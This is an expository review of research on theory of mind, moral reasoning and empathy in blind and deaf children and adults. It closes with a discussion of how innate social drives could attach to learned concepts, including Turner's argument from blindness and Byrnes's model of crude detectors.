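These findings suggest that children with purely ocular blindness probably come to understand false beliefs somewhat late, by less than two years, and catch up by adulthood. If so, sight contributes partly to theory of mind, and its absence causes a temporary delay. Late access to language seems to do more lasting harm. Richardson and colleagues note that deaf adults who never had access to a sign language still do worse on theory-of-mind tasks.

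### Features that resemble autism

Some researchers have compared blind children with autistic children, because both may repeat other people's phrases, play less symbolically, have trouble with conversation and be late to understand beliefs. Domenici and colleagues cite an estimate that autism is 30 times as common among blind people as among sighted people. Hobson attributed the resemblance to both groups experiencing shared attention less often, though for different reasons.

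Hobson and Anthony Lee later followed up a small group of congenitally blind children who had met the criteria for autism, and reported in 2010 that most of them no longer did. Domenici and colleagues take this as evidence that autism-like features in blind children can be reversible, whereas in sighted autistic children they usually persist. The blind children were still blind at follow-up, so blindness alone cannot have sustained the features. The features may have faded because the children found other ways to join in with people, especially through language.

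Some features of autism may also mean something different in a blind child. A boy who repeats what his aunt said may be working out what it means, or trying to keep her talking to know she is still there. Blind children are often keen to join social activities and interested in objects they can share, while autism typically involves less of this interest. But the small follow-up does not show that autism in blind children always fades. Some blind children are also autistic, and a brain fault that causes blindness may make autism more likely.

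### How blind adults' brains respond to stories about minds

By adulthood, blind people do as well as sighted people on simple tests of what others believe and feel, but they could be reaching the same answers by a different process. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) used fMRI to look for such a difference.

In sighted adults, reasoning about other people's thoughts activates a consistent group of brain regions. The best known is the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, above and behind each ear. The others are the medial prefrontal cortex (on the midline behind the forehead), the precuneus (further back on the midline), and grooves towards the front of the temporal lobes.

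Researchers had good reason to expect the temporoparietal junction to need sight, because it lies next to regions that respond when people watch others' bodies and actions, and it might have acquired its function from them during childhood.

In one experiment, blind and sighted adults listened to stories about people's beliefs and stories about maps, photographs and audio recordings. A photograph can misrepresent the world just as a belief can, so the comparison separates thinking about minds from thinking about representations in general. According to Bedny and Saxe, the brain regions that responded more to the stories about beliefs were the same size and in the same place in both groups.

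Another experiment tested the simulation account more directly. It used stories about people who learned something either by seeing it or by hearing it. If people understand another person's visual experience by re-creating their own, blind people should process the stories about seeing differently from sighted people. Bedny and colleagues found no brain region in which the difference in response to the two kinds of story varied between blind and sighted people.

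However, blind people might take "see" to mean "perceive", without distinguishing between the senses. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, tested this by looking at the pattern of activity within a brain region rather than its average strength. Scientific American's *A blind person understands the way a sighted friend "sees" the world* describes an early version of the study with nine congenitally blind and 13 sighted adults. In one story, Gladys comes home and sees a note from a friend on her front door, and in another she hears a telephone message from a friend. The two kinds of story produced different patterns in the temporoparietal junction in both groups, so the blind participants' brains did distinguish between someone else seeing something and hearing it.

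These groups were small, so the research could easily have missed a modest difference between blind and sighted adults. But the finding of distinct patterns for seeing and hearing is harder to dismiss than an absence of differences. According to MIT News, the 2009 study leaves open whether genes fix the location of these regions or other experience, such as language, shapes it.

### Weaker responses in blind children

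Richardson and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 blind children aged 4 to 17 and 114 sighted children of similar ages, 18 of whom wore blindfolds. The children listened to 20-second stories about someone's thoughts and feelings, someone's appearance and relationships, or objects. The researchers measured how strongly each brain region responded and how selective it was, meaning how much more it responded to thoughts and feelings than to other facts about people. Sighted children whose right temporoparietal junction is more selective tend to do better on theory-of-mind tasks.

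| Measure | Blind children compared with sighted children |
|---|---|
| Response in the standard regions | Weaker, and not significantly greater for stories about minds |
| Selectivity in the places where each child responded most | No significant difference |
| Synchrony between the regions | Lower than in all the sighted children together, but not significantly lower than in the blindfolded ones |
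| Increase in response with age | Steeper |

With the usual statistical correction, the researchers found no brain region in the blind group that responded reliably more to stories about minds than to stories about objects. With a more lenient threshold, they found activity in the precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex and both temporal lobes, but only a small cluster in the left temporoparietal junction. The difference in selectivity between the right temporoparietal junction and the other regions was also smaller than in sighted children.

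Richardson and colleagues conclude that blind children's responses are similar in kind to those of sighted children but weaker, and that the difference probably disappears later in childhood. The steeper increase with age and the normal results in adults support this. But they scanned each child only once, so they inferred the growth by comparing younger children with older ones.

Differences in attention could also explain part of the result. After each story, the children were asked whether another sentence belonged to it. Blind children were right about 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the type of story, and sighted children about 88% to 91%. Children who follow a story less closely will probably respond to it less strongly, whatever it is about. Sighted children who were blindfolded also had weaker responses than those without blindfolds, so scanning conditions affect the measurement.

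The groups' similar selectivity is also weaker evidence than it seems. For each child, the researchers measured selectivity in the 80 tiny volumes of brain tissue that responded most strongly to stories about minds relative to stories about objects. Choosing tissue this way can exaggerate selectivity in both groups and make them look more alike.

### Hearing other people's actions and feelings

Many researchers who favour the simulation account emphasise a network of brain regions, often called the mirror system, that is active both when people act and when they watch others act. Emiliano Ricciardi and colleagues used sounds, such as those of hand actions, to investigate whether this system needs visual experience to develop. Bedny and Saxe report that people blind from birth activate much the same parietal, prefrontal and temporal regions as sighted people when they listen to actions such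 as knocking or clapping.

This result is compatible with the simulation account, because a blind woman has clapped and knocked on doors herself. She can re-create these movements when she hears them, even though she has never watched anyone make them. Bedny and Saxe nevertheless favour a more abstract explanation for at least one region, in the left temporal lobe. In their experiments, this region responded as strongly to the verb "to think" as to "to kick", in blind and sighted people alike, so it cannot simply store images of movement.

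Lettieri and colleagues (2024) studied emotion in people born blind, people born deaf, and people who could see and hear. They compared brain activity during a full-length film, which participants saw, heard or both, with ratings of the emotions it aroused. In the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, activity distinguished kinds of emotion in a similar way whichever senses people used or had grown up with, but in other regions the organisation depended on their sensory history. The brain therefore does not seem to need either sight or hearing to develop its usual overall organisation of emotion.

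The evidence is more mixed on how well blind people recognise emotions in a voice. Domenici and colleagues cite one study in which blind people were better and faster than sighted people at detecting fear and anger, and another in which they were worse at both. Several studies found that blind children did worse than sighted children, particularly when they had to judge the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words. Blind and sighted people were equally accurate at hearing whether a speaker was smiling, and their facial muscles responded similarly. So people may copy a smile they hear even if they have never seen one.

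### What this means for the simulation account

Adults who have never seen can reason correctly about what a sighted person knows from seeing, and their brain activity differs when they think about what someone knows from seeing rather than from hearing. This is strong evidence against the strict version of the simulation account, on which people can understand only what they have experienced, and against both strict and early necessity for this ability.

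Supporters of simulation could reply that blind people build their idea of seeing from their other senses. A blind man may think of sight as touch that works at a distance. Bedny and Saxe argue that this should produce a detectable difference in brain activity between blind and sighted people, but none appeared. However, they also describe how the visual part of the brain comes to respond to sound, touch and even language in blind people. A region in the same location in blind and sighted people may therefore process different information in each group.

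The evidence from blindness also cannot refute the theory that people understand others' beliefs and desires by simulating them. A blind girl has been mistaken, disappointed and jealous, and she could predict where Sally will look for her marble by imagining putting down a marble herself and coming back to find it gone. The ability that false-belief tasks test depends mostly on experiences she shares with sighted people.

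Simulation may still play some part in learning about sight. Bedny and Saxe describe an experiment with sighted babies in which only those who had worn an opaque blindfold expected that an adult wearing it could not see. Blind children cannot learn this way, which may be why they are slow to understand when something blocks another person's view. But this does not explain their delay on tasks that use songs and familiar objects. Richardson and colleagues also did not find that blind children did significantly worse on questions about what characters had seen, though they tested only 12 blind children and the scores leaned slightly in that direction. The general delay more likely comes from not seeing other people's reactions, or from having fewer early exchanges about shared objects.

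In the adult studies, the researchers told participants whatever they needed to know. Participants who heard that Gladys sees a note did not have to work out where she was looking. Danziger's patients did well with described injuries and worse with silent accidents. A blind person may similarly reason well about a friend's disappointment but have no way to notice it if the friend says nothing. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* raises the question of whether ordinary conversation gives blind people enough information to infer what others think and feel as well as sighted people do.

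Diderot's suspicion was about blind people's compassion, which has been studied far less than their understanding of other people's beliefs. Domenici and colleagues describe research on empathy in blind people as negligible. The few studies suggest that blind adults have adequate empathy, but the reviewers consider the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.

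## Moral judgement and conduct in blind and deaf children

Psychologists have studied how blind and deaf children reason about right and wrong more often than whether they feel compassion. The psychologist usually tells a child a story and asks who behaved worse, or what someone ought to do and why.

### How researchers score moral reasoning

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget introduced the method in 1932 with pairs of short stories. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the best-known pair. John doesn't know there is a tray behind the dining-room door, and he breaks fifteen cups when he opens it. Henry breaks one cup while climbing up to take jam when his mother is out. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier, and why. Children under six usually chose John, who did more damage, while older children chose Henry, who was doing something he shouldn't.

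Other stories were about punishment. In one, a boy puts off fetching the bread until the family has none for dinner. The child picks the fairest of three penalties: no ride on the merry-go-round, no bread for the boy, or his parents refusing to help the next time he asks. Younger children tend to choose a penalty unrelated to the offence, and older ones prefer one that lets the boy feel the effect of what he did. In another story, a mother gives the larger piece of cake to her more obedient daughter. A child who approves is putting reward and punishment (retributive justice) ahead of equal shares (distributive justice). Older children more often want equal shares.

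James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s for adolescents and adults. It grew out of the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug for his dying wife when the druggist is charging ten times what it cost to make. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave rather than their answers. At his Stages 1 and 2, people care about punishment and their own interests. At Stages 3 and 4, they care about approval and the law, and at higher stages, about principles.

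Rest replaced the interview with a list of twelve issues for each story, such as whether Heinz risks going to jail or what values should govern how people treat one another. Respondents rate the importance of each issue, then rank the four most important. The first choice usually earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, and the score is the share of points given to issues of principle. A girl who ranks such issues first and third gets six points out of ten for that story.

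Neither test measures what a child would do, or whether she feels sorry for someone who is worse off. Piaget's method also underestimates young children. Macmillan reports that preschoolers are more likely to recognise bad intentions when researchers show the story on video, which makes the intentions as noticeable as the broken cups. Critics have objected that Kohlberg's stages favour Western ideas about individual rights.

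Some later dilemmas come closer to testing empathic concern. In one that Macmillan describes, a boy on his way to a birthday party meets another boy with an injured leg. If he goes for help, he will miss the cake and games. The best-known studies of blind children used Piaget's stories or Rest's test instead.

### Blind children's scores

Markoulis (1988), in *Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children*, compared children aged 6 to 12 who were blind from birth with sighted children of the same age and social background. The blind children developed more slowly in both logical reasoning and overall moral reasoning. But they developed in the same way as the sighted children on the choice between retributive and distributive justice.

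This exception may arise because children argue out loud about who got more cake, and blind children can hear these arguments. The story of the cups is harder for a blind child, because she has to judge John by what he could have known about a tray he hadn't seen, and blind children are often somewhat late to understand what other people know. This explanation is only a guess, and when researchers test several kinds of moral reasoning, the groups may score about the same on one of them by chance.

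The largest recent studies come from Tehran. *Comparison of Moral Reasoning among Students with and without Visual Impairment* (Khajeh Hosseini, Farrokhi and Asadzadeh, 2019) compared 40 blind or partially sighted pupils aged 11 and 12 with 40 sighted pupils on the Defining Issues Test. The sighted pupils averaged 12.1 points and the visually impaired pupils 9.4, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. A gap of that size would put the average visually impaired pupil below roughly 97% of the sighted pupils.

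In a second study, *The Comparing of possess of development of Ethical Reasoning in Adolescents*, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019) tested 60 blind and 60 sighted pupils aged 11 to 18. The blind pupils had lost their sight before age five, and the researchers excluded anyone with an intellectual or other disability. The table combines their figures for boys and girls.

| Age | Sighted pupils: average score (number) | Blind pupils: average score (number) | Blind pupils compared with sighted |
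|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 13.8 (18) | 9.9 (12) | 3.9 lower |
| 13–14 | 15.8 (12) | 14.3 (12) | 1.6 lower |
| 15–16 | 18.3 (12) | 19.3 (12) | 0.9 higher |
| 17–18 | 22.8 (18) | 25.5 (24) | 2.7 higher |

Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues report a significant difference between blind and sighted children's scores up to the age of 14 and none after that. But their figures for the 17- and 18-year-olds are inconsistent. They report a t-statistic of −2.5 with a p-value of 0.170. In a group of that size, the p-value should be about 0.017, so this looks like a misplaced digit. If it is, the blind participants in this age group scored significantly higher than the sighted ones.

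A developmental delay could explain why blind pupils catch up with sighted pupils, but not why they overtake them. The researchers tested each pupil once, so the study can't show how any one child's moral reasoning changed. The younger and older groups were different people, and the blind pupils still at school at 18 may have been unusually good students. On this test, many people who went blind very young reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as well as sighted people of their age.

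### Schooling, logic and friends

Schooling is the most obvious alternative explanation for the low scores at 11 to 14. *Moral reasoning development norms for defining issue test 2 dit2* (2024), which covers a newer version of Rest's test, shows that scores generally rise with education. Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues attribute the low scores to Iran's separate schools for the blind, where pupils meet fewer people and lessons concentrate on academic subjects. They acknowledge that they did not control for social class, the severity of the impairment or the age at which it began. Their first paper describes recruiting from boys' schools but reports results for 20 girls in each group.

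Neither Tehran paper describes how the blind pupils took the written test. A sighted pupil can look back over the twelve issues while she ranks them. If someone reads them aloud to a blind pupil, she has to remember them, which is probably harder at 11 than at 17. This extra demand on memory could by itself produce a gap between blind and sighted pupils that shrinks with age.

Comparing the two studies also gives some reason to doubt that lack of sight caused the gap. The first included partially sighted pupils and the second only blind ones, yet the gap at ages 11 and 12 was about 1.8 standard deviations in both. If sight helped children reason about morality, the gap should have been smaller in the first study. The similar gaps suggest a cause that both groups shared, such as their schools or the way they took the test, although the second comparison included only twelve blind pupils.

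General reasoning ability is hard to separate from moral reasoning. Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues cite Yvette Hatwell's 1966 finding that blind children were about four years behind sighted children on Piaget's reasoning tasks. Markoulis found that cognitive ability seemed to influence moral development more in blind children than in sighted ones. Blind children who are behind in logic may therefore be behind on moral stories because of it. To test this, researchers would have to compare blind and sighted children with equal reasoning ability, but Markoulis matched them on age and social background.

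Friends may also affect moral development. Piaget thought that children stop treating rules as fixed commands mainly by playing and arguing with other children, who have no more authority than they do. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, blind infants are less likely than sighted ones to start an interaction, and their parents tend to be more directive. Piaget's theory implies that a sighted child with the same experiences would also be slow to stop treating rules as fixed. But Macmillan notes that there is little evidence that contact with other children matters in itself, and that its quality, such as whether the children cooperate, probably matters more. A blind girl with two close friends at a special school might therefore be at no disadvantage.

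These results rule out the claims that moral reasoning requires sight and that it requires sight early in life, unless a little sight in the first years is enough. Sight could still contribute to moral reasoning, but schools, the test format and slower general reasoning could account for the whole delay.

### Deaf children who are behind in logic

Moral reasoning and logic both developed slowly in blind children, but deaf children show a different pattern. Markoulis and Christoforou (1991), in *Sociomoral Reasoning in Congenitally deaf children as a function of cognitive maturity*, tested 70 children aged 7 to 13 who were deaf from birth, and hearing children of the same age and social background. They used stories about clumsiness, stealing and justice, and three of Piaget's logical tasks. One of these was conservation of substance, in which a child has to understand that rolling a ball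 of clay into a sausage doesn't change the amount of clay.

The deaf children developed logical reasoning more slowly than the hearing children, but their moral reasoning was comparable. If the hearing group, like the deaf group, had about 70 children, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation or more but could have missed a small one.

Many psychologists in Piaget's tradition held that logical maturity is necessary but not sufficient for moral maturity. If so, some children will be logically mature but morally immature, and hardly any will be the reverse. Markoulis and Christoforou found this pattern in the hearing children, but in the deaf children they found no meaningful connection between logical and moral maturity. They suggested, but did not test, that deaf children who lack the logical groundwork find other ways to take someone else's point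 of view, such as watching people closely and responding to their feelings. The logical tasks may also have been a poor measure of deaf children's logic, since a child can fail one by misunderstanding the question.

*The Structure of Moral Reasoning in Hearing-Impaired Students* (1988) describes 15 profoundly deaf students aged 12 to 15 who read Kohlberg's dilemmas, watched them on video in American Sign Language and then answered questions. The students reasoned at Stages 1 and 2. In Kohlberg's long-term study of American boys, those stages were typical at age 10, while most boys of 14 and over reasoned mainly at Stage 3.

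The two results need not conflict. A child can answer Piaget's question about the cups in a few signs, but in Kohlberg's interview she has to explain and defend her view at length. A student who learned her first language late would be at a much greater disadvantage in the interview.

### Late access to language

About 95% of deaf children are born to hearing parents who do not sign, according to *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*. The others usually sign from birth, and they reach the same milestones in language and thinking as hearing children. Comparing the two groups comes close to separating the effects of deafness from those of late language, because all the children are deaf but only some have had to wait for a language they can fully perceive. The comparison is imperfect because, as *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* reports,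 children of signing families also have fewer additional conditions and a lower risk of neurological damage.

Deaf children who learn neither to sign nor to speak at the usual age are slow to understand other people's beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, from 2025, describes studies in which deaf children of hearing parents were several years behind in language and also late to understand false beliefs. The researchers designed the tasks to use as few words as possible, so the children were probably not just failing to understand the question. Children did better if they had larger vocabularies and if they understood sentences such as "he thinks that the marble is in the basket", in which one clause contains another.

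Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, compared deaf children who had signed from birth with those who started later. They asked the children about false beliefs and moral matters in two tasks, one that relied on language and one that used very little. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

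| Questions | Later signers | Signers from birth |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, task relying on language | 80% | 82% |
| False belief, task with little language | 52% | 61% |
| Moral, task relying on language | 70% | 91% |
| Moral, task with little language | 74% | 73% |

On the task that relied on language, children who had started signing later did worse on the moral questions, even after the researchers accounted for their current age. On the task with little language, they did as well on average as children who had signed from birth. This suggests that late signers have trouble with moral questions mostly when the questions are in language. But the children who had signed from birth scored 91% on the first task and only 73% on the second, so the second may have been too difficult or confusing to reveal a gap. The difference in the effect of late signing between the two tasks was also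 only just significant.

The late signers' brains also responded less selectively to mental states. Richardson's team later found weaker responses in blind children than in sighted children, but no significant difference in selectivity. Learning language late may therefore affect this system more than blindness does, although the samples were small and nobody has compared the two groups directly.

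Early language does not remove every difference. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on advanced theory-of-mind tasks, such as understanding sarcasm. A small group who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. The reviewers note that the groups also differed in how well they answered the control questions, and that the test was probably written and so may have measured reading.

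*Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs* reports that hearing parents of deaf children who had received cochlear implants by the age of 20 months rated their children's understanding of other minds lower than parents of hearing children rated theirs. Although 20 months is early for the operation, it is late for a first language because these children had already missed more than a year of hearing people talk.

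This evidence suggests that lacking a shared language is more likely to cause lasting trouble than lacking a sense. Parents who sign can tell a deaf baby why her brother is upset, but if her parents cannot sign, she may see him crying and get no explanation.

### Learning prejudice from talk

The same conversations can pass on bad values. In *Blinded by Sight* (2014), the American legal scholar Osagie Obasogie describes his interviews about race with more than a hundred people who had been blind from birth. He found that they thought of race much as sighted people do, in terms of physical features that they could not see, and that race affected how they dealt with others. They had learned this from family and other people around them.

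Blind people can pick up some clues to a person's background by ear, such as an accent, but they cannot hear skin colour. A blind child can learn a stranger's skin colour, and the idea that it ought to matter, only from other people. A father who tells his blind daughter that the boy next to her is crying and could do with a hug may also tell her that the boy's family are not the sort of people they mix with. She has little chance of checking either statement herself.

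Obasogie interviewed adults about their own lives, so his interviews can't show how prejudiced blind people are compared with sighted people. They do make it harder to believe that blindness protects anyone from the prejudices of their community. Mélanie de Salignac learned modesty from her mother in much the same way.

### What the children do

Hao and Wu (2019), in *Deaf Children's Moral Behavior, Moral Reasoning and Emotion Attribution*, observed conduct as well as judgement. Their first experiment tested lying and sharing in 37 deaf children and 39 hearing children, all aged 6 to 11, and in 33 deaf adolescents aged 12 to 16. The adolescents had a similar vocabulary to the hearing children. The deaf children lied no more than the hearing children but shared less. The deaf adolescents shared about as much as the hearing children.

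In a second experiment, with 20 deaf and 30 hearing children, the deaf children kept pace in moral reasoning but lagged in attributing emotions to themselves in moral situations, such as saying how they would feel after doing something wrong. Hao and Wu suggest that knowing the rules may be enough to keep a child from breaking them but not to make her generous.

The deaf children reasoned as well as the others but shared less, which illustrates why reasoning scores cannot stand in for conduct. It is less clear why they shared less. The adolescents' results fit the idea that sharing grows with language, but the adolescents were also several years older than these children. The study had no group of hearing adolescents, so it can't show whether the deaf adolescents had caught up with others their age. With groups of 37 and 39, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference in lying.

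There is less evidence on the conduct of blind children. Beth Stephens and Katherine Simpkins set out to study it in a 1974 report on the reasoning, moral judgement and moral conduct of people blind from birth, but few studies seem to have followed. Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues described research on the moral reasoning of people with visual impairments as very limited in their first paper, which did not cite the 1974 report.

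Reasoning scores also do not reliably predict how a child will behave. Macmillan reports that people who reason at a higher level are more likely to help others and less likely to be delinquent. But Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Tarry and Emler that found no link between moral reasoning level and delinquency. They also cite a 2008 Chinese study in which pupils with sensory impairments scored lower than other pupils on moral judgement, though the researchers warned that the lower scores did not mean these pupils behaved differently.

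## How concern for others could be innate when the senses differ

Blind and deaf children learn much of what they know about right and wrong through language. But explaining to a girl why her brother is crying would do little if she did not care at all whether he cried, and part of children's concern for others may be innate. If so, genes must produce it in children whose senses differ greatly.

### What genes can reach

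Genes can attach an innate reward to a raw sensory signal fairly easily, because the nerves from the eye, the ear and the skin arrive at much the same places in every brain. A circuit connected to the nerves from the eye could release reward whenever a simple pattern appeared, such as a round face with large eyes. Some helpful behaviour may need little more than this. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) mentions an experiment in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they were on friendly terms. He suggests that rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and that other rats may find the squeak rewarding in itself.

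People can feel concern about things that no sense organ detects. A woman who reads in a letter that her cousin's business has failed may feel sorry for him at once, but she can think "my cousin is in trouble" only because she has learned about cousins, money and reading. Different people's brains probably use different cells to represent that thought. Byrnes calls the difficulty of attaching an inborn feeling to such a thought the symbol grounding problem. He compares what the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) learns to a huge table of numbered entries without labels. Genes would have to connect the right entries to the right feelings before any of the entries existed.

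### Turner's argument from blindness

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that genes cannot solve this problem directly. He started from a similar difficulty in his own field, which is that nobody can say in advance where a concept such as "tree" will form inside an AI system during training. Turner considered a possible way out for the brain. Perhaps concepts build on one another in a reliable order, from edges to shapes to people, so that the concept of a person ends up in roughly the same place in everyone. Genes could then build a circuit that checks that place and produces the right feelings whenever it is active. His case against this idea relies on people born blind:

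1. Suppose such a circuit exists, and it looks where the concept of a person usually forms in sighted people.
2. The functional areas of the brain develop very differently in someone born blind, so her concept of a person probably forms somewhere else.
3. The circuit would therefore miss it, and she would lose any important feelings or values that depend on the circuit.
4. Blind people care about others anyway.
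5. So either there is no such circuit, or it is not an important cause of blind people's concern, in which case it fails to explain what it was meant to explain.

Turner thought there was no such circuit. He allowed that evolution might have found some other way to detect that a person is thinking about other people, but he put the chance at under 4%, so he concentrated on explanations that did not need an elaborate workaround. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate to about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s criticism of the idea of instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate does not help explain how it develops. Turner's later figures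 were for a broader claim, that genes have access to several interesting mental events, so they are not directly comparable with the first.

An evolutionary psychologist objected that the argument proves too much, since genes build hearts and spines without access to the finished structures. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, replied that the argument concerns only how an inborn circuit could find one concept among the many that a brain has learned. This reply seems right, because genes can build a heart without having to find it among learned concepts.

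The fifth step is weaker than it looks. If a blind woman cares about others without the circuit, then the circuit is not necessary for caring, but it could still contribute in sighted people, who might have a second source of concern that she lacks. Turner would presumably reply that an explanation that covers everyone makes the extra circuit superfluous. That is a reasonable preference for simplicity, but it does not rule out a second source. The fourth step is also less secure than everyday experience suggests, because there has been little research on empathy in blind people.

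### Is the concept really somewhere else?

Turner inferred the second step from the general reorganisation of the blind brain, but the most direct evidence counts against that step. Bedny and colleagues found that the same brain regions responded in blind and sighted adults listening to stories about beliefs.

The meta-analysis *Social cognition in the blind brain* appears to support Turner instead. It pooled the locations of activity from published scans in which participants processed information about other people, and found no region that was significantly active in both early blind and sighted groups. But this kind of analysis can miss shared activity if the studies are few or their tasks too varied. Even in the sighted groups, it found only one cluster, about a cubic centimetre in size, towards the back of the right temporal lobe. Sighted people normally use a much larger network when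 they think about others, so the method probably missed a good deal. On the narrower question of how people think about other people's thoughts, Bedny's result is better evidence.

If the concept of a person is in the same place in blind and sighted brains, the argument from blindness is much weaker. A circuit that checked that place would work in blind people too, so their concern for others would no longer be evidence against such a circuit. One of Turner's critics had already said that differences in the physical layout of the blind brain might not affect the concept of a person at all. The same critic suggested that genes could locate a concept by its distance from simpler ones whose position is predictable, such as "something hot is touching my elbow", which blind children also have.

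But activity in the same place does not prove that an inborn circuit uses that activity. The smallest volume that a typical scanner can distinguish contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and neighbouring groups of them can do different jobs. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) used sharper images to study a region that seemed to respond both to stories about thoughts and to unexpected events that redirect attention, and found two separate regions side by side. Koster-Hale's team could distinguish stories about seeing from stories about hearing only by the fine pattern of activity within a region. A circuit that responded to the region as a whole would react to any thought about anybody's mind, whether or not the person was suffering.

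The place might also be the same for a more ordinary reason. Genes largely determine the long-range connections that control what kind of information reaches each patch of cortex, so each patch tends to learn similar things in everyone. Byrnes accepts this but says it is not a sufficient explanation. Hearing that Xiu finds you attractive feels very different from hearing that Fang does, although the brain builds both experiences from the same kinds of information in the same areas.

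Finally, Bedny's participants were adults. If an inborn circuit shapes children's values, it would have to work during childhood, and Richardson's team found weaker brain responses in blind children than in sighted children.

### Several crude detectors that train a learned one

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes cannot point to a learned concept directly, but thinks that they can teach the brain to find it. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, the striatum (a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning from reward) and the amygdala, learns almost everything during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the inborn drives. His account can be worked through for a blind girl whose brother falls over and cries:

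1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person. Some respond to faces or to the way people walk, but others respond to voices, touch and smell. Any of them can switch on one common signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). The brother's voice switches it on in the girl.
2. The detectors also pull her attention towards him, so that what she learns next is about her brother and not about the song in her head.
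3. Learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, pick up which of her thoughts accompany the flag. In time the thought of her brother is enough to switch it on when he is at school.
4. Other learning circuits have found out from her own body which patterns in the cortex go with being upset. When the flag comes on, her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second, and the patterns that represent feelings settle into whatever fits her brother. The circuits then signal "upset", although she is not.
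5. The inborn part of the brain receives this signal while the flag is on, and treats it as someone else's distress. If she regards her brother as a friend, the result is unpleasant for her and his relief is rewarding. If she regards him as an enemy, the effect reverses, and she is pleased that he fell.

The circuits have to stop learning during the fourth step. The girl's own body is calm, so if they kept learning, they would correct "upset" as a mistake. Byrnes therefore supposes that they learn only while she is attending to her own body.

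The third step matters because concern has to outlast the sight or sound of suffering. *Social drives 1* (2025), a follow-up by Byrnes, explains why with the example of a large spider. If only the sight of the spider were punishing, a man would soon learn to feel better by closing his eyes. So the brain has to treat the belief that a spider is nearby as bad in itself. Similarly, if only the sound of crying troubled a father, he could solve the problem by going out to the garden. Many people do avoid other people's suffering this way, and Byrnes thinks his mechanism explains that too, since looking away also stops the unpleasant feeling.

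Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. He calls the detectors and the circuits that learn from them "rock-solid in my mind", is fairly confident about the lapse of attention, and describes the compassion circuit as speculative and oversimplified. The main evidence for the detectors is that nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species without having to learn to. Nobody has found the flag. Byrnes guesses that it is in the hypothalamus, and proposes looking for it by tracing where the output of a face detector goes. His newer paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a 26-page preprint that he still calls a sketch.

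In this account, sight is only one of several ways to switch on the flag, so a blind child should develop ordinary concern for others, perhaps a little later because she has fewer occasions to learn from. Her inability to imagine what other people see should not matter either. Byrnes argues that the inborn drives respond only to what others seem to feel, because the hypothalamus can use a signal for fear or pain but not the information that somebody is looking at a saxophone.

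Insensitivity to pain should disrupt this process more, because the fourth step relies on the child's own feelings. A girl who has never felt pain has no circuit trained to signal it, so seeing a crushed finger cannot trigger that signal. But she has been frightened, lonely and disappointed, and has a working signal for displeasure in general. If she has learned to think of injuries as terrible for other people, seeing one can trigger that signal instead. She should care about an injured friend but respond less strongly to the injury itself, which is close to what Danziger's team found. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because Byrnes wrote long after those results appeared.

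### Empathy without any special circuit

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a speculative essay, suggests that empathy needs no dedicated mechanism. Byrnes's earlier essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) describes how empathy could arise without one. For example, a man learns to cringe when someone is about to punch him in the stomach. His mental representations of "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlap, so he also cringes slightly when he sees someone else get punched there.

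Byrnes objects that this response would not last without help, because each time the man cringes and nothing happens to his own stomach, his brain can learn to tell the two situations apart. Byrnes therefore adds the flag and the pause in learning. The objection is persuasive if the brain corrects such errors efficiently, but that is hard to establish, and most people still wince at other people's injuries well into old age.

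### Goals set through the body's own signals

A critic thought Turner's argument began too late in evolutionary history. Animals were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before they had a cortex, using chemical and nervous circuits that kept the body in certain states. When the cortex evolved, genes only had to connect it to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition, and did not have to find "food" or "danger" among the cortex's concepts.

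On this view, genes set a goal such as "not hungry" in terms of the body, and the cortex learns by itself which things in the world affect hunger. Because the cortex constantly predicts the body's signals, its concepts are connected to them. A man who merely thinks about a stranger with a knife feels his heart speed up and plans to avoid the stranger. His genes never identified the concept "stranger with a knife" in his cortex, but they have in effect made him afraid of such a stranger. The critic believed that sexual desire and love for one's family could arise similarly.

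Turner conceded that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas. He also did not see how internal signals make love for family any easier to specify. Fear of a stranger with a knife is fear for one's own body. But when a woman's cousin loses his business, nothing happens to her body unless she already cares about him, which still leaves unexplained why his trouble should disturb it. Being held and fed by relatives might partly explain it, by making their company calming and their absence or distress upsetting.

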